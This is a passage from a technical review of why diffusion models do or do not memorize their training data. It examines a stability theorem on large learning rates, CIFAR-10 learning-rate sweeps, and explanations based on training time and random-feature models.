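$$s^\star(y) = \frac{\mu\,\mathbb{E}[W] - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{ds^\star}{dy}(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}[W] - 1\right).$$

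The slope therefore depends on how uncertain the origin of $y$ is. Take training points at −1 and 1 with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu^2 = 1 - \sigma^2 = 0.99$. Near either noisy cluster, the origin is practically certain, so the variance is close to zero and the slope is about $-1/\sigma^2 = -100$. Midway between the clusters, both origins are equally likely and the variance is 1, so the slope is $100 \times (99 - 1) = 9800$.

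The score must decrease through each training point to pull nearby noisy points towards it, so it has to rise between the two. Almost all of the rise occurs in a narrow strip at the centre, where the score goes from −96 at $y = -0.03$ to 96 at $y = 0.03$. Halving the noise level to 0.05 changes the slope at the training points to −400 and the slope at the centre, which grows as $1/\sigma^4$, to about 159,000. If the data came from a standard normal distribution instead, the true score in this setting would be $-y$ at every noise level, with a slope of −1.

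Wu and colleagues measure jaggedness by a weighted roughness, as in the regression bound. Its weight $\pi(y)$ is again largest near the centre of the data and is zero outside their range. They prove that

$$\int \left|\frac{d^2 s^\star}{dy^2}\right| \pi(y)\,dy \;\ge\; \frac{\mu^3 n \Delta^3}{2^{12}\,\sigma^4}$$

when there are at least ten points and the noise is small enough that $16n^3 e^{-\mu^2\Delta^2/4\sigma^2} \le 1$. Up to a logarithmic factor, this condition means that the gaps between the points are wider than the noise.

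The proof repeats the two-point calculation for every gap. At the midpoint between two neighbours, each has a weight of at least $1/n$, so the variance of $W$ is at least the squared gap divided by $2n$, however low the noise is. At the training points, the variance goes to zero exponentially fast as the noise falls. The slope must therefore rise and fall by an amount of order $1/\sigma^4$ in every gap, and summing over the gaps in the middle half of the data gives the bound. The constant is far from tight. For 20 evenly spaced points with gaps of 0.05 and $\sigma = 0.005$, the bound is about 980, while the roughness calculated directly is about 630,000.

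This jaggedness arises because the score has to switch from one training point to the next, whereas a regression curve through noisy labels bends to follow random errors in the labels. In score matching at low noise, the targets contain almost no random error once the noisy point is known, because each noisy point lies so close to one training point that the added noise is easy to work out. The smallest possible loss therefore goes to zero exponentially fast as $\sigma$ falls. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* finds that in high dimensions, the remaining error in the targets is also exponentially small in the dimension. It concludes that the classical reason for stopping training early, to avoid fitting noise in the labels, does not apply here.

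### Noise in the objective makes the loss smooth

The stability argument requires the loss to have a second derivative. In regression, that derivative may not exist when a knot falls on a training point. A neuron's bias affects the output only for inputs on the active side of its knot, so the gradient can jump as the knot crosses the point.

The loss $\mathcal{R}_n$ has no such jumps because the noise spreads each training point into a Gaussian. Moving a knot slightly moves only a thin slice of that Gaussian from one side of the knot to the other, so the gradient changes smoothly. Its derivative with respect to the bias includes a new term, the product of the outer weight, the error at the knot and the Gaussian density there. Wu and colleagues use this argument to prove that the loss is twice differentiable at every parameter setting.

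Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage over regression, where they think SGD tends to align knots with data points and the assumption that a second derivative exists rarely holds. Qiao and colleagues found no knots on training points in their own runs, which suggests that the problem is less common than Wu and colleagues believe. The problem does not arise in score matching. Wu and colleagues expect the same approach to work for other training methods that add noise to the objective, such as dropout.

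### How much bending stability allows

The Hessian of $\mathcal{R}_n$ is a sum of three terms, one of which measures how strongly the output responds to the parameters, averaged over noisy training points. The largest eigenvalue of this term is at least twice the squared length of the average gradient. The same steps as in regression then show that this eigenvalue is at least $4/m$ times the weighted roughness.

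The published proof of this step swaps a maximum over directions with an average over the noise, which is not valid in general. Averaging the gradient over the noise first, as described here, fixes the step. This changes the weight $\pi$ slightly but does not affect the later bounds.

The other two parts of the Hessian depend on the errors of the fit and could cancel some of the curvature. One of them pairs each neuron's outer weight with its bias, and the other is the new term from the moving knots. Wu and colleagues limit both in terms of the loss. Since stability requires the largest eigenvalue to be at most $2/(m\eta)$, the width $m$ cancels, and every linearly stable minimum satisfies

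$$\int |s_\theta''(y)|\,\pi(y)\,dy \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\eta} + \frac{\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_n}}{2} + \frac{A}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\max\left\{\sqrt{2n\mathcal{R}_n},\; \left(\sqrt{2\pi e}\,A\sigma n \mathcal{R}_n\right)^{1/3}\right\}.$$

The terms after $1/(2\eta)$ vanish as the loss goes to zero. A similar inequality holds at any parameter setting, with the sharpness at that setting in place of the limit, so the argument also covers a run that hovers at the edge of stability without converging.

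The cube root arises because the loss measures the average error, while the new Hessian term depends on the error at individual knots, which could be larger. Suppose the error has a spike of height $h$ at a knot. The slope of the network is at most $A$, so the spike can be as narrow as about $h/A$, adding only about $h^3/(A\sigma)$ to the average squared error. A network with very large outer weights could therefore have large errors at its knots and still have a very low loss. The bound has to allow for this case, whether or not training ever produces such a network.

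### Combining the two bounds

The lower bound on roughness covers $s^\star$ alone, and a network might come close to $s^\star$ in loss without copying its steepest parts. Those parts lie midway between training points, where few noisy points fall, so the network can smooth them out at little cost. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a weaker lower bound for every network with a low loss. If $\Delta \ge 8\sigma/\mu$ and the loss is at most $1/(16n\sigma^2)$, then

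$$\int |s_\theta''(y)|\,\pi(y)\,dy \;\ge\; \frac{\mu n^2\Delta}{2^{11}\,\sigma^2}.$$

The proof relies on the sign of the score. If the loss is low, the network's output must be positive somewhere just to the left of each noisy cluster and negative somewhere just to the right. The output therefore has to rise from negative to positive between neighbouring clusters, so its slope is at least zero somewhere between them. Near each cluster, the slope has to get close to $-1/\sigma^2$, and the low loss guarantees at least 64 per cent of that steepness. The slope must therefore keep changing between these levels across the data.

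The required roughness now grows as $1/\sigma^2$ instead of $1/\sigma^4$. Stability allows about $1/(2\eta)$, so the two bounds conflict once $\eta$ exceeds a multiple of $\sigma^2$. The main theorem states this precisely. There is a noise level $\sigma_0$, which depends on $\mu$ and the training points, such that for every $\sigma \le \sigma_0$ and every learning rate

$$\eta > \frac{2^{12}\sigma^2}{\mu n^2 \Delta},$$

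all linearly stable minima satisfy

$$\mathcal{R}_n(s_\theta) - \mathcal{R}_n(s^\star) \;>\; \frac{\pi n^5\mu^3\Delta^3}{2^{36}\sqrt{e}\,A^4\sigma^4}.$$

In the last formula, $\pi$ is the number 3.14... The excess loss on the left-hand side is the average squared distance between the learned score and $s^\star$ at noisy training points. SGD with a learning rate above the threshold therefore cannot settle arbitrarily close to $s^\star$, the function that copies the data.

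The roughness of the exact function $s^\star$ grows as $1/\sigma^4$, so a network that reproduced it in every detail would be unstable at learning rates of order $\sigma^4$, far below the theorem's threshold of order $\sigma^2$. The threshold is higher because the theorem covers all networks with nearly the same loss.

### The size of the guarantee

Concrete numbers show how far from $s^\star$ the theorem keeps the network. Take $n = 20$ points with a smallest gap of $\Delta = 0.05$ and a noise level of $\sigma = 0.005$, so that $\mu$ is almost exactly 1. The threshold for the learning rate is

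$$\frac{4096 \times 0.000025}{400 \times 0.05} \approx 0.005.$$

For the excess loss, we substitute the suggested limit $A = C_n/\sigma^6$. The product $A^4\sigma^4$ in the denominator becomes $C_n^4/\sigma^{20}$, so the guaranteed excess is

$$\frac{\pi n^5\mu^3\Delta^3}{2^{36}\sqrt{e}\,C_n^4}\,\sigma^{20} \;\approx\; \frac{1.1\times 10^{-8}}{C_n^4} \times 9.5\times 10^{-47}.$$

Since $C_n$ is at least 1, this is at most about $10^{-54}$. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of $1/\sigma^2 = 40{,}000$ at this noise level, so the guaranteed distance from the exact solution is negligible.

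A noise level of 0.005 is too high for the theorem to apply to these points. The proof requires $e^{-\mu^2\Delta^2/32\sigma^2}$ to be smaller than a quantity proportional to $1/A^4$, but at $\sigma = 0.005$ the exponential is 0.04 and that quantity is below $10^{-59}$. If the points are evenly spaced, the condition holds only once the noise level falls to roughly 0.0006. At that level, the threshold is about 0.00007 and the guaranteed excess is below $10^{-72}$.

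Most of the weakness comes from the term that contains $A$ in the stability bound. The lower bound on roughness is much more robust, because it applies to every network with a loss below $1/(16n\sigma^2)$, which is 125 at $\sigma = 0.005$. Choosing $A$ more carefully does not help enough, because $A$ must be at least as large as the total change in the slope of $s^\star$ for the network to represent $s^\star$. That total is about 38 million for evenly spaced points at this noise level. Even at that minimum, the formula for the excess gives less than $10^{-29}$. A stronger theorem would have to show that training does not produce the narrow error spikes that the bound allows.

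The theorem therefore rules out exact convergence, but it does not show that the learned score is far enough from $s^\star$ to prevent copying. By Pidstrigach's theorem, a model whose score is close enough to $s^\star$ still copies its training data. Standard quantitative results on sampling also show that when the score error is small at every noise level, the distribution of the samples is close to the one the exact score would produce. A network at the theorem's minimum distance from $s^\star$ at every level would effectively copy its training data.

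The theorem gives only a lower limit on a trained network's distance from an exact fit. The actual distance may be much larger, as it visibly is in the paper's experiments. But the paper's subtitle, *Large Learning Rates in Denoising Score Matching Prevent Memorization*, is a stronger claim than the one the paper proves.

The distance in the theorem is also an imperfect measure of copying, since it only counts errors near noisy training points. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* analyses a kernel model of a very wide network, with about as many data points as dimensions. This model can reach zero average training loss by forming narrow bumps around the noisy training points. The sampler never reaches these bumps, so it does not reproduce the data. A very low training loss therefore need not lead to copying in high dimensions. The samples are still poor, because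 the learned score away from the bumps has become the score of pure noise.

### What counts as a large learning rate

A learning rate can be very small and still count as "large" in this theorem. The proof requires $\sigma \le \mu\Delta/8$, among other conditions, so wherever the theorem applies, the threshold is at most $64\mu\Delta/n^2$. For the 20 points with gaps of at least 0.05, this bound is 0.008. If 1,000 points are drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1, the smallest gap is of order $1/n^2$, or about a millionth. The noise level must then be below about $10^{-7}$, and the threshold is below $10^{-10}$.

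Ordinary learning rates are far above such values, though the comparison is rough because each step in the theorem multiplies the gradient by $m\eta$ and practical networks use other scalings. At a sufficiently low noise level, the theorem therefore applies to learning rates of both 0.01 and 0.1. It gives the same guarantee for both, since $\eta$ does not appear in the formula for the excess loss, so it does not predict that the higher rate moves the network further from $s^\star$. The stability bound, with its leading term $1/(2\eta)$, does suggest such a trend, because it allows less roughness at higher rates.

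More data does not clearly strengthen the effect either. For uniformly drawn points, $n^2\Delta$ stays roughly constant as $n$ grows, so the threshold at a given noise level hardly changes, while the range of noise levels where the theorem holds shrinks. Wu and colleagues list the influence of sample size and dimension among their open questions. They justify their focus on low noise by saying that the last steps of sampling, where the noise is lowest, are known to be critical for memorization.

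### Step size or gradient noise

A large learning rate also makes SGD noisier, because the step size multiplies the random error in each gradient estimate. The added noise offers another explanation for any protection from copying. Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar (2026), in *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon*, interpret the result of Wu and colleagues this way and find it unsurprising that a large step discourages memorization.

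Wu and colleagues already address this explanation in an appendix, where they replace SGD with gradient descent on the exact loss $\mathcal{R}_n$, averaging over all training points and all possible noise at each step. The gradient then has no random error, but the same limit on the sharpness applies, with the same proof. The instability therefore comes from the size of the step, as in the two-valley example.

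The appendix proves that the effect does not require gradient noise, but it leaves open how much noise adds to it in ordinary training. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, smaller batches led to lower sharpness at the same learning rate. Farghly and colleagues also give noise a protective role. They measure how much the learned score changes when one training point is replaced, since a model that copies its data would change a lot. For SGD with weight decay, a cap on gradient size and a learning rate that decays quickly enough, their upper bound on this change grows with the number of steps. When they add a Gaussian approximation of the gradient noise, the bound no longer grows.

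Athreya and colleagues also use the word memorization differently, to describe a model that produces the same or similar outputs for long stretches of training. They explain this as a temporary collapse that noise can disturb. A model could repeat itself without copying any training example, so their analysis is not direct evidence about copying. Training with a very large number of noise draws at each step would distinguish between the two explanations, because it would remove most of the gradient noise without changing the step size.

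### From the theorem to practical diffusion models

The theorem's most obvious restriction is that it covers only one-dimensional data. Wu and colleagues argue that understanding this case well provides a basis for studying higher dimensions, and that it has already shown that the smallest gap between data points matters. They expect copying to be harder to learn in high dimensions, where gaps tend to be wider. They suggest that Nacson and colleagues' extension of the stability bound could lead to a theorem for many dimensions. That may be difficult, because a network with high-dimensional inputs can satisfy such a bound and still overfit.

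The theorem also assumes plain SGD, but most diffusion models are trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Stability then depends on the curvature after this rescaling. A direction with high curvature can be stable if Adam takes small steps along it, so the limit on ordinary sharpness does not carry over directly.

Wu and colleagues point out that their proof still works if the learning rate varies, provided it never falls below some positive minimum, which then replaces $\eta$. A schedule that decays to zero has no such minimum, so the theorem does not cover it.

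Practical models also rarely predict the score itself. Many predict the added noise, and others predict a velocity, which combines the noise and the clean data. Wu and colleagues use noise prediction in their own diffusion experiments because it is numerically more stable. At a single noise level, predicting the noise only multiplies the ideal output by $-\sigma$, but this changes the balance between the two bounds. A low loss now requires a roughness of order $1/\sigma$ instead of $1/\sigma^2$, while stability still allows about $1/(2\eta)$. If we keep only these leading terms, the threshold becomes

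$$\eta \approx \frac{2^{10}\sigma}{\mu n^2 \Delta}.$$

For the 20 points at $\sigma = 0.005$, the estimate is about 0.26, compared with about 0.0013 for score prediction. The ideal velocity in the common straight-line version of these models also has slopes of order $1/\sigma$ near the training points, so the same estimate applies there. The mechanism still works with these targets, but at low noise it needs a much larger learning rate than with score prediction. The theorem also treats each noise level in isolation, whereas the sharpness of a single network trained on all levels depends on how the training loss weights them.

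Even a proof that the model cannot copy its training data would not guarantee good samples. Wu and colleagues state that their results do not show that a larger learning rate improves the quality of the generated data. As the allowed roughness approaches zero, the network can only represent a straight line, and the best straight-line score generates a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of the training data. This is an excellent result if the true distribution is Gaussian, but if the data form two tight clusters at −1 and 1, about 38 per cent of the samples would fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no data. In that case, too large a learning rate would produce samples that are new but do not resemble the data.

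Finally, the theorem describes only where training can settle, and practitioners usually stop training diffusion models long before that point. Marion and Wu, who proved the theorem with two coauthors, stress this limitation in their 2026 paper. They now think early stopping mostly explains why large models don't copy their training data. They still see a role for the learning rate during training, though not at its end. They call for a theory of these intermediate stages and suggest applying the theory of central flows to score matching.

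## Diffusion models trained at different learning rates: from ten points to CIFAR-10

The minimum distance that the theorem guarantees between a trained network and the exact solution that copies the training data is negligible, so evidence of a larger effect has to come from experiments. Wu and colleagues ran several on small synthetic data sets, and Marion and Wu followed with image models trained on parts of CIFAR-10.

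### Twenty points on a line

In the simplest experiment, the training data were 20 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Wu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to learn the score at one noise level. They repeated this at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5 and compared each learned score with the empirical optimal score $s^\star$.

A comparison of learning rates has to account for the length of training. With small steps, the distance covered along the gradient flow is the learning rate times the number of steps. If all runs had the same number of steps, those with low learning rates might not reach $s^\star$ only because they had not covered enough distance. Wu and colleagues therefore made the number of epochs (passes through the data) inversely proportional to the learning rate, with 200,000 epochs at a rate of 0.01. All runs then covered about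 the same distance along the flow, so the differences between them should come from the finite size of the steps.

The learned score came closer to $s^\star$ as the learning rate fell. At the lower of two noise levels, where $s^\star$ is more jagged, getting close required a smaller rate. A repeat with ten-dimensional data gave the same pattern. In both cases, the final sharpness was lower at higher rates, as expected from the stability argument.

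These runs were far outside the range of the theorem. One of the noise levels was 0.57, with $\mu = 0.81$. The smallest gap among 20 standard normal numbers is typically about 0.01, so the theorem would apply only at noise levels below roughly 0.001. At 0.57 the noisy clusters overlap heavily and $s^\star$ is fairly smooth. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorem, but it shows the same tendency under much milder conditions, with differences large enough to see on a plot.

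### Ten points in the plane

A score that differs from $s^\star$ can still produce copies, so Wu and colleagues also trained complete diffusion models and generated samples from them. The training data were ten points in the plane, drawn from a round Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 2. The network learned to predict the added noise at 100 noise levels. They trained one model at a learning rate of 2 for 20,000 epochs and another at 0.05 for a million. The learning rate times the number of epochs is 40,000 for the first and 50,000 for the second, so the two runs are closely matched, with slightly more training for the slow one by this measure.

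At a learning rate of 0.05, the samples clustered around the ten training points, much as they did when the sampler used the exact formula for $s^\star$. At a learning rate of 2, they spread out and looked more like draws from the target distribution.

Each training step used a batch of 5,000 noisy points, or about 500 noisy copies of each training point. Averaging over so many points removes much of the random error in the gradient. This makes step size a more likely explanation than gradient noise, although Wu and colleagues did not vary the batch size to check.

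They then compared distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that can be estimated from samples. By this measure, the output of the model trained at the high learning rate was close to a Gaussian fitted to the ten training points. This is consistent with the stability bound, because the bound allows only straighter scores as the learning rate rises, and a linear score generates exactly this Gaussian.

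The target in this experiment was Gaussian, so a fitted Gaussian was about the best possible fit. It would have been a poor fit for a target such as two tight clusters. All the training data in these experiments came from Gaussian distributions, so the results cannot show whether a model learned the target or was too constrained to learn anything else.

A final experiment kept the learning rate at 0.5 and raised the dimension from 2 to 1,000. The samples became less similar to the training points and, by the same distance measure, closer to a fitted Gaussian. But the measure is weak in high dimensions because it compares points through a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Two independent draws from the target in 400 dimensions are typically about 57 apart, and the kernel is practically zero at that distance.

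### The CIFAR-10 sweeps

Marion and Wu wanted to observe image models shift from generating new images to copying training images. This was difficult because a model trained on very few images copies them without ever producing good new ones, while a standard run on a large data set produces good new images but no copies within a feasible training time. They therefore trained on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images of CIFAR-10 and kept 5,120 test images for comparison.

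The models were U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image diffusion, with 3 to 201 million parameters. They used rectified flow, the straight-line version of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity. Training used Adam with a running average of the weights, batch sizes from 16 to 128, and learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $5\cdot10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $4\cdot10^{-4}$. Training diverged at higher learning rates.

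Marion and Wu detected copies with SSCD, a network that turns an image into a list of features designed for recognising copies. They counted a generated image as a copy if the cosine similarity between its features and those of at least one training image exceeded 0.6. They measured fidelity with FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features of generated and real images onto many directions and compares the two distributions along each.

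They dated the onset of memorization to when the test loss begins to separate from the training loss. The first copies of training images probably appear somewhat later. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found a consistent delay between the two events in models trained on celebrity faces.

The table summarizes how each setting affected the runs of Marion and Wu.

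| Setting | Range | Effect of an increase on the onset of memorization | Effect of an increase on the best fidelity before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Model parameters | 3 to 201 million | Earlier | Better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | Earlier in steps, in proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ to $4\cdot10^{-4}$ | Later on a normalized time axis | Better |

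### What a later onset means

The last entry on onset is easy to misread. Marion and Wu plotted their results against a normalized training time,

$$T = \tau \cdot \frac{2048}{N}\cdot\frac{B}{16}\cdot\frac{\eta}{10^{-5}},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of training images and $B$ the batch size. With 2,048 images and batches of 16, a step at the lowest learning rate counts as 1 and a step at the highest counts as 40. If a higher rate only made training faster in proportion, the curves for different rates would coincide on this axis. They did not, and the onset came later at higher rates.

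Suppose, for example, that memorization begins after 40,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which is a normalized time of 400,000. If quadrupling the rate sped up memorization proportionally, it would begin after 10,000 steps. If it began after 20,000 steps instead, the normalized time would be 800,000, so the onset would appear twice as late on the plot even though the model started to memorize in half as many steps.

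A higher learning rate would delay memorization, measured in training steps, only if the normalized onset increased by a factor of more than four, the ratio of the rates in this example. Marion and Wu report no such shift. They say that beyond a certain rate, raising it further no longer speeds up training proportionally, and they relate this to the edge of stability. With a fixed number of steps, a higher rate therefore can't be expected to delay memorization, and the model may start copying training data sooner.

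A delay on the normalized axis is still informative, because gradient flow would produce none. Part of it could come from the running average of the weights, which covers roughly the last 10,000 steps. If Marion and Wu evaluated the averaged weights, as is usual, their measurements lagged behind training by about that many steps. This lag takes up 40 times more of the normalized axis at the highest learning rate than at the lowest. But it takes up even more at a batch size of 128 and the default rate of $10^{-4}$, and the curves for different batch sizes still coincided. The averaging therefore probably explains little of the delay.

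### Better samples before copying begins

Higher learning rates and smaller batches both improved fidelity, which Marion and Wu measured as the smallest sliced Wasserstein distance reached before memorization began. Neither had much effect after that. The share of copies rose about equally fast at every batch size. This surprised them because they had thought the extra gradient noise of small batches might slow memorization.

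The two effects of the learning rate may be connected, because a run whose onset comes later on the normalized axis has more effective training time to reach a low distance. This would not explain the effect of small batches, since batch size did not change the normalized onset.

Small batches may help because of the structure of their noise. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a link between the noise of SGD and the curvature of the score matching loss, and confirms it in diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The noise is stronger in directions where the loss is sharper, so it tends to push the parameters out of sharp regions and towards flat ones. Smaller batches have more of this noise. The link does not depend on the architecture, but it has not yet been connected to sample quality at a given stage of training.

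The effect of batch size on the onset of memorization differs between experiments. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 128 points in 64 dimensions. The number of steps before memorization stayed the same from batches of 8 up to the full data set, whereas in the CIFAR-10 runs it was inversely proportional to batch size. Adam may account for part of the difference. It divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. For small batches, that size is mostly noise and is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so larger batches make more progress per step. This effect would speed training up by a factor of about 2.8 from a batch size of 16 to 128, but the CIFAR-10 results imply a factor of 8.

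### An unexplained rise in the distances

In Marion and Wu's default run, with 2,048 images and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the distances between generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again. They had expected the distances to fall while the model improved and to rise once it began to memorize. For a while during the run, the model had a low training loss but generated images whose distribution was far from the real one.

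This resembles double descent in supervised learning, where test error rises and then falls again as a model grows or trains longer. But classical double descent appears as a gap between results on training and test data. Here the distances to training and test images moved together, so Marion and Wu attribute the behavior to the dynamics of optimization. They suspected that the network learns high noise levels, which determine an image's overall composition, before low ones, which determine its details. To check, they split the loss by noise level, but they found no meaningful pattern.

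They also point out a similar rise and fall in the FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues, most visibly for 1,024 training images. The rise and fall did not appear in their experiments on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs. Favero and colleagues trained a model of about half a billion parameters on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and describe a simpler pattern, in which FID fell to 5.4 at about the onset of memorization, when there were no copies, and then rose.

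The double descent complicates comparing learning rates, because two runs stopped after the same number of steps may be at different points of the rise and fall. One can then look worse for reasons unrelated to the best quality it can reach. Comparing the best distance before onset, as Marion and Wu did, avoids much of this problem and excludes low distances that a model reaches later by copying.

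### The end point and the path

The stability theorem restricts which solutions training can settle on. In the CIFAR-10 sweeps, however, the benefits appeared before training settled and largely disappeared once memorization began, when a limit on the final solution should matter most. Marion and Wu conclude that the learning rate regularizes training in a different way from the one stability theory describes.

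They nevertheless call the better fidelity at higher learning rates consistent with the 2025 theorem, which is generous because the theorem contains no prediction about fidelity. The sweeps support the broader idea that large steps regularize diffusion models, but not the specific claim that large steps prevent copying at the end of training.

The theorem excludes only a nearly exact fit, so continued copying is consistent with it. Learning rates high enough to prevent copying might also be too high for training to work. In the CIFAR-10 sweeps, training diverged above $4\cdot10^{-4}$.

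Stability could also limit roughness in the middle of training. The inequality between sharpness and roughness holds at every parameter setting, so if a run reached the edge of stability early, its roughness would be limited from then on. Testing this would require measuring sharpness during training, which Marion and Wu do not report. They infer that their highest learning rate is near the edge of stability because training diverges above that rate, but this is weaker evidence than measurements showing that sharpness hovers at the limit. In the CIFAR-10 models of *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues fell during training, but this doesn't settle the question because the largest eigenvalue could still have risen.

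There is better evidence linking copying to a more strongly curved function. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the loss bends as the input image changes, rather than as the parameters change. They trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images and on two sets of faces. The curvature at training images rose throughout training. In the face models, the curvature at held-out images followed it at first, then separated from it when copying began to accelerate. The measure did not predict how often the model would copy a particular image. Sule and colleagues also did not vary the learning rate, so their results do not show whether large steps lead to a smoother function.

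One existing theory does cover the path of training, and its guarantee gets weaker with larger steps. For SGD with a learning rate that decays quickly enough, Farghly and colleagues bound the gap between performance on training data and on new data after $K$ steps with $N$ examples. The bound is of order

$$\frac{K^{a/(a+1)}}{N},$$

where $a$ grows with the step size. For $a = 1$ the gap can grow like the square root of the number of steps, and for $a = 9$ almost in proportion to it. As an upper bound, this does not show that larger steps cause more memorization. It does mean that the observed benefit of a high learning rate during training still lacks a theory.

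### Evidence from other optimizers and schedules

The closest other studies compare optimizers or learning-rate schedules and provide only indirect evidence about the rate itself. *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that takes steps of roughly equal size in all directions, including those where the gradient is small. In a simplified model of such training, each coefficient moves towards its target at a constant speed equal to the learning rate $\eta$, so it covers half of a distance $s$ in time $s/(2\eta)$. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the time to memorization, but it also halves the time needed to learn the useful structure of the data. Changing the rate in this model rescales time without providing a better point at which to stop training.

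Wang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with Muon until the models reached a set quality, then gradually switched to SGD with momentum. After reaching that quality, these models took 8.32 times as long to start copying training images as models trained with Muon alone. SGD moves slowly in directions with small gradients, and in the simplified model those directions hold the details of individual training examples.

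Comparisons between optimizers also depend on the learning rate chosen for each. Bonnaire and colleagues trained on synthetic data with one fixed rate for each optimizer, and Adam reached both good samples and memorization in far fewer steps than SGD. Favero and colleagues gave each optimizer the highest rate at which training was stable, and on synthetic sequences the two began to copy training data after about the same number of steps. The tasks and models differed, but the second result suggests that some of Adam's apparent speed in the first test could come from the choice of rates.

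Learning-rate schedules can affect sample quality without a corresponding change in the loss. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that two methods, one of which holds the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowers it, could produce worse samples despite reasonably good loss values. It tentatively attributes this to the effect of the whole path of training on the final model. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, although the benchmark concerns sample quality, not copying.

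Bonnaire and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the learning rate as the main explanation, which is that models with the same finite rate, architecture and optimizer memorize small data sets and generalize from large ones. One of their models, trained on 1,024 faces at a constant rate of 0.01, produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million steps 47.2 per cent of its output was copies.

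## Training time and architecture as competing explanations

The model trained on 1,024 faces began to copy after longer training, with no change in its learning rate. Diffusion models may therefore avoid copying because training stops before copying begins. Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues developed this explanation independently in 2025, and both found that the training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

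### How long memorization takes

The memorization time is the number of training steps after which a model starts to memorize. Bonnaire and colleagues measured it using between 128 and 32,768 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to grayscale. They trained a U-Net, which had 4 million parameters in the main runs, using SGD with momentum and batches of at most 512 images. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images and counted copies with the distance test that Gu and colleagues used.

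Image quality, measured by FID, peaked after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the data set. Copies of training images began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is about 307,000 steps with 1,024 images and about 9.8 million with 32,768. The period in which a model produces good new images therefore gets longer as the data set grows. With fewer than about 330 images, there would be no such period, because copying would begin before quality peaked. Doubling the width of the network roughly halved the number of steps before quality peaked and the number before copying began.

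Memorization time grows in proportion to the number of images even when the model sees each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues found this by training on the full batch with 128 to 512 images, so that every step used every image. The growth therefore isn't just a result of each image coming up less often in a larger data set when the batch size is fixed.

Favero and colleagues found the same growth in a wider range of models. They trained their half-billion-parameter networks with Adam on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They defined the memorization time as the first step at which the gap between validation and training loss exceeds a fixed threshold. This time grew as a power of the number of images, with an exponent close to 1. A fit to the runs with at most 2,048 images predicted the memorization time for 16,384 images to within 12 per cent. After 262,144 steps, copies made up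 about 1 per cent of the output for the largest data set and all of it for the smaller ones.

They also trained a text diffusion model on 64 to 1,024 passages of Wikipedia, each 256 characters long. Its memorization time grew in the same way, and it eventually reproduced passages with only a few wrong characters. When they trained Stable Diffusion further on up to 8,192 images, the loss gap again opened later for larger data sets.

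### Why individual examples take longer to learn

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two stages with a random-feature model, a network simple enough to solve exactly. At one noise level it computes

$$s_A(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\,A\,\phi\!\left(\frac{Wy}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $p$ is the number of neurons. The inner weights $W$ are random and never change, so training adjusts only the outer weights $A$. Because the output is linear in $A$, the loss is quadratic, and its curvature is the same at every setting of $A$.

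The curvature along a direction in $A$ depends on how much moving the weights in that direction changes the output, averaged over all noisy training points. Broad structure, such as the overall spread of the data, affects the output at nearly every point, so the corresponding directions have high curvature. A detail of one training image affects the output only near that image, where a fraction $1/n$ of the noisy points lie, so the corresponding directions have low curvature.

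When $p$ is much larger than $n$, and $n$ much larger than $d$, the exact solution contains two groups of directions that matter. About $d$ directions have curvatures of order $p/d$, which depend on the data distribution but not on which examples are in the training set. About $n$ directions have curvatures of order $p/n$ and encode the individual examples. The remaining directions affect neither the training loss nor the test loss. Gradient descent learns each direction in a time inversely proportional to its curvature, so learning the individual examples takes about $n/d$ times as long as learning the broad structure, or about 32 times as long with 100 dimensions and 3,200 examples.

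The training and test losses fall together during the first stage, but in the second the test loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. If $n$ exceeds $p$, the network can no longer represent the copying solution, however long training lasts. Limited capacity and limited training time can therefore both prevent copying, in different ranges of data set size.

Favero and colleagues reach a similar result for kernel methods. To memorize a training point, a model has to learn the strong inward pull of the empirical score in a small region around it. They show that fitting this local pull takes a time of at least order

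$$\frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where $\nu$ depends on the smoothness of the kernel. It is 1 for very wide ReLU networks and 2 for random features. Halving the noise level therefore doubles this minimum time for the ReLU network and quadruples it for random features. Experiments with a one-hidden-layer network confirmed the dependence on both $n$ and $\sigma$, including in networks whose inner weights moved substantially.

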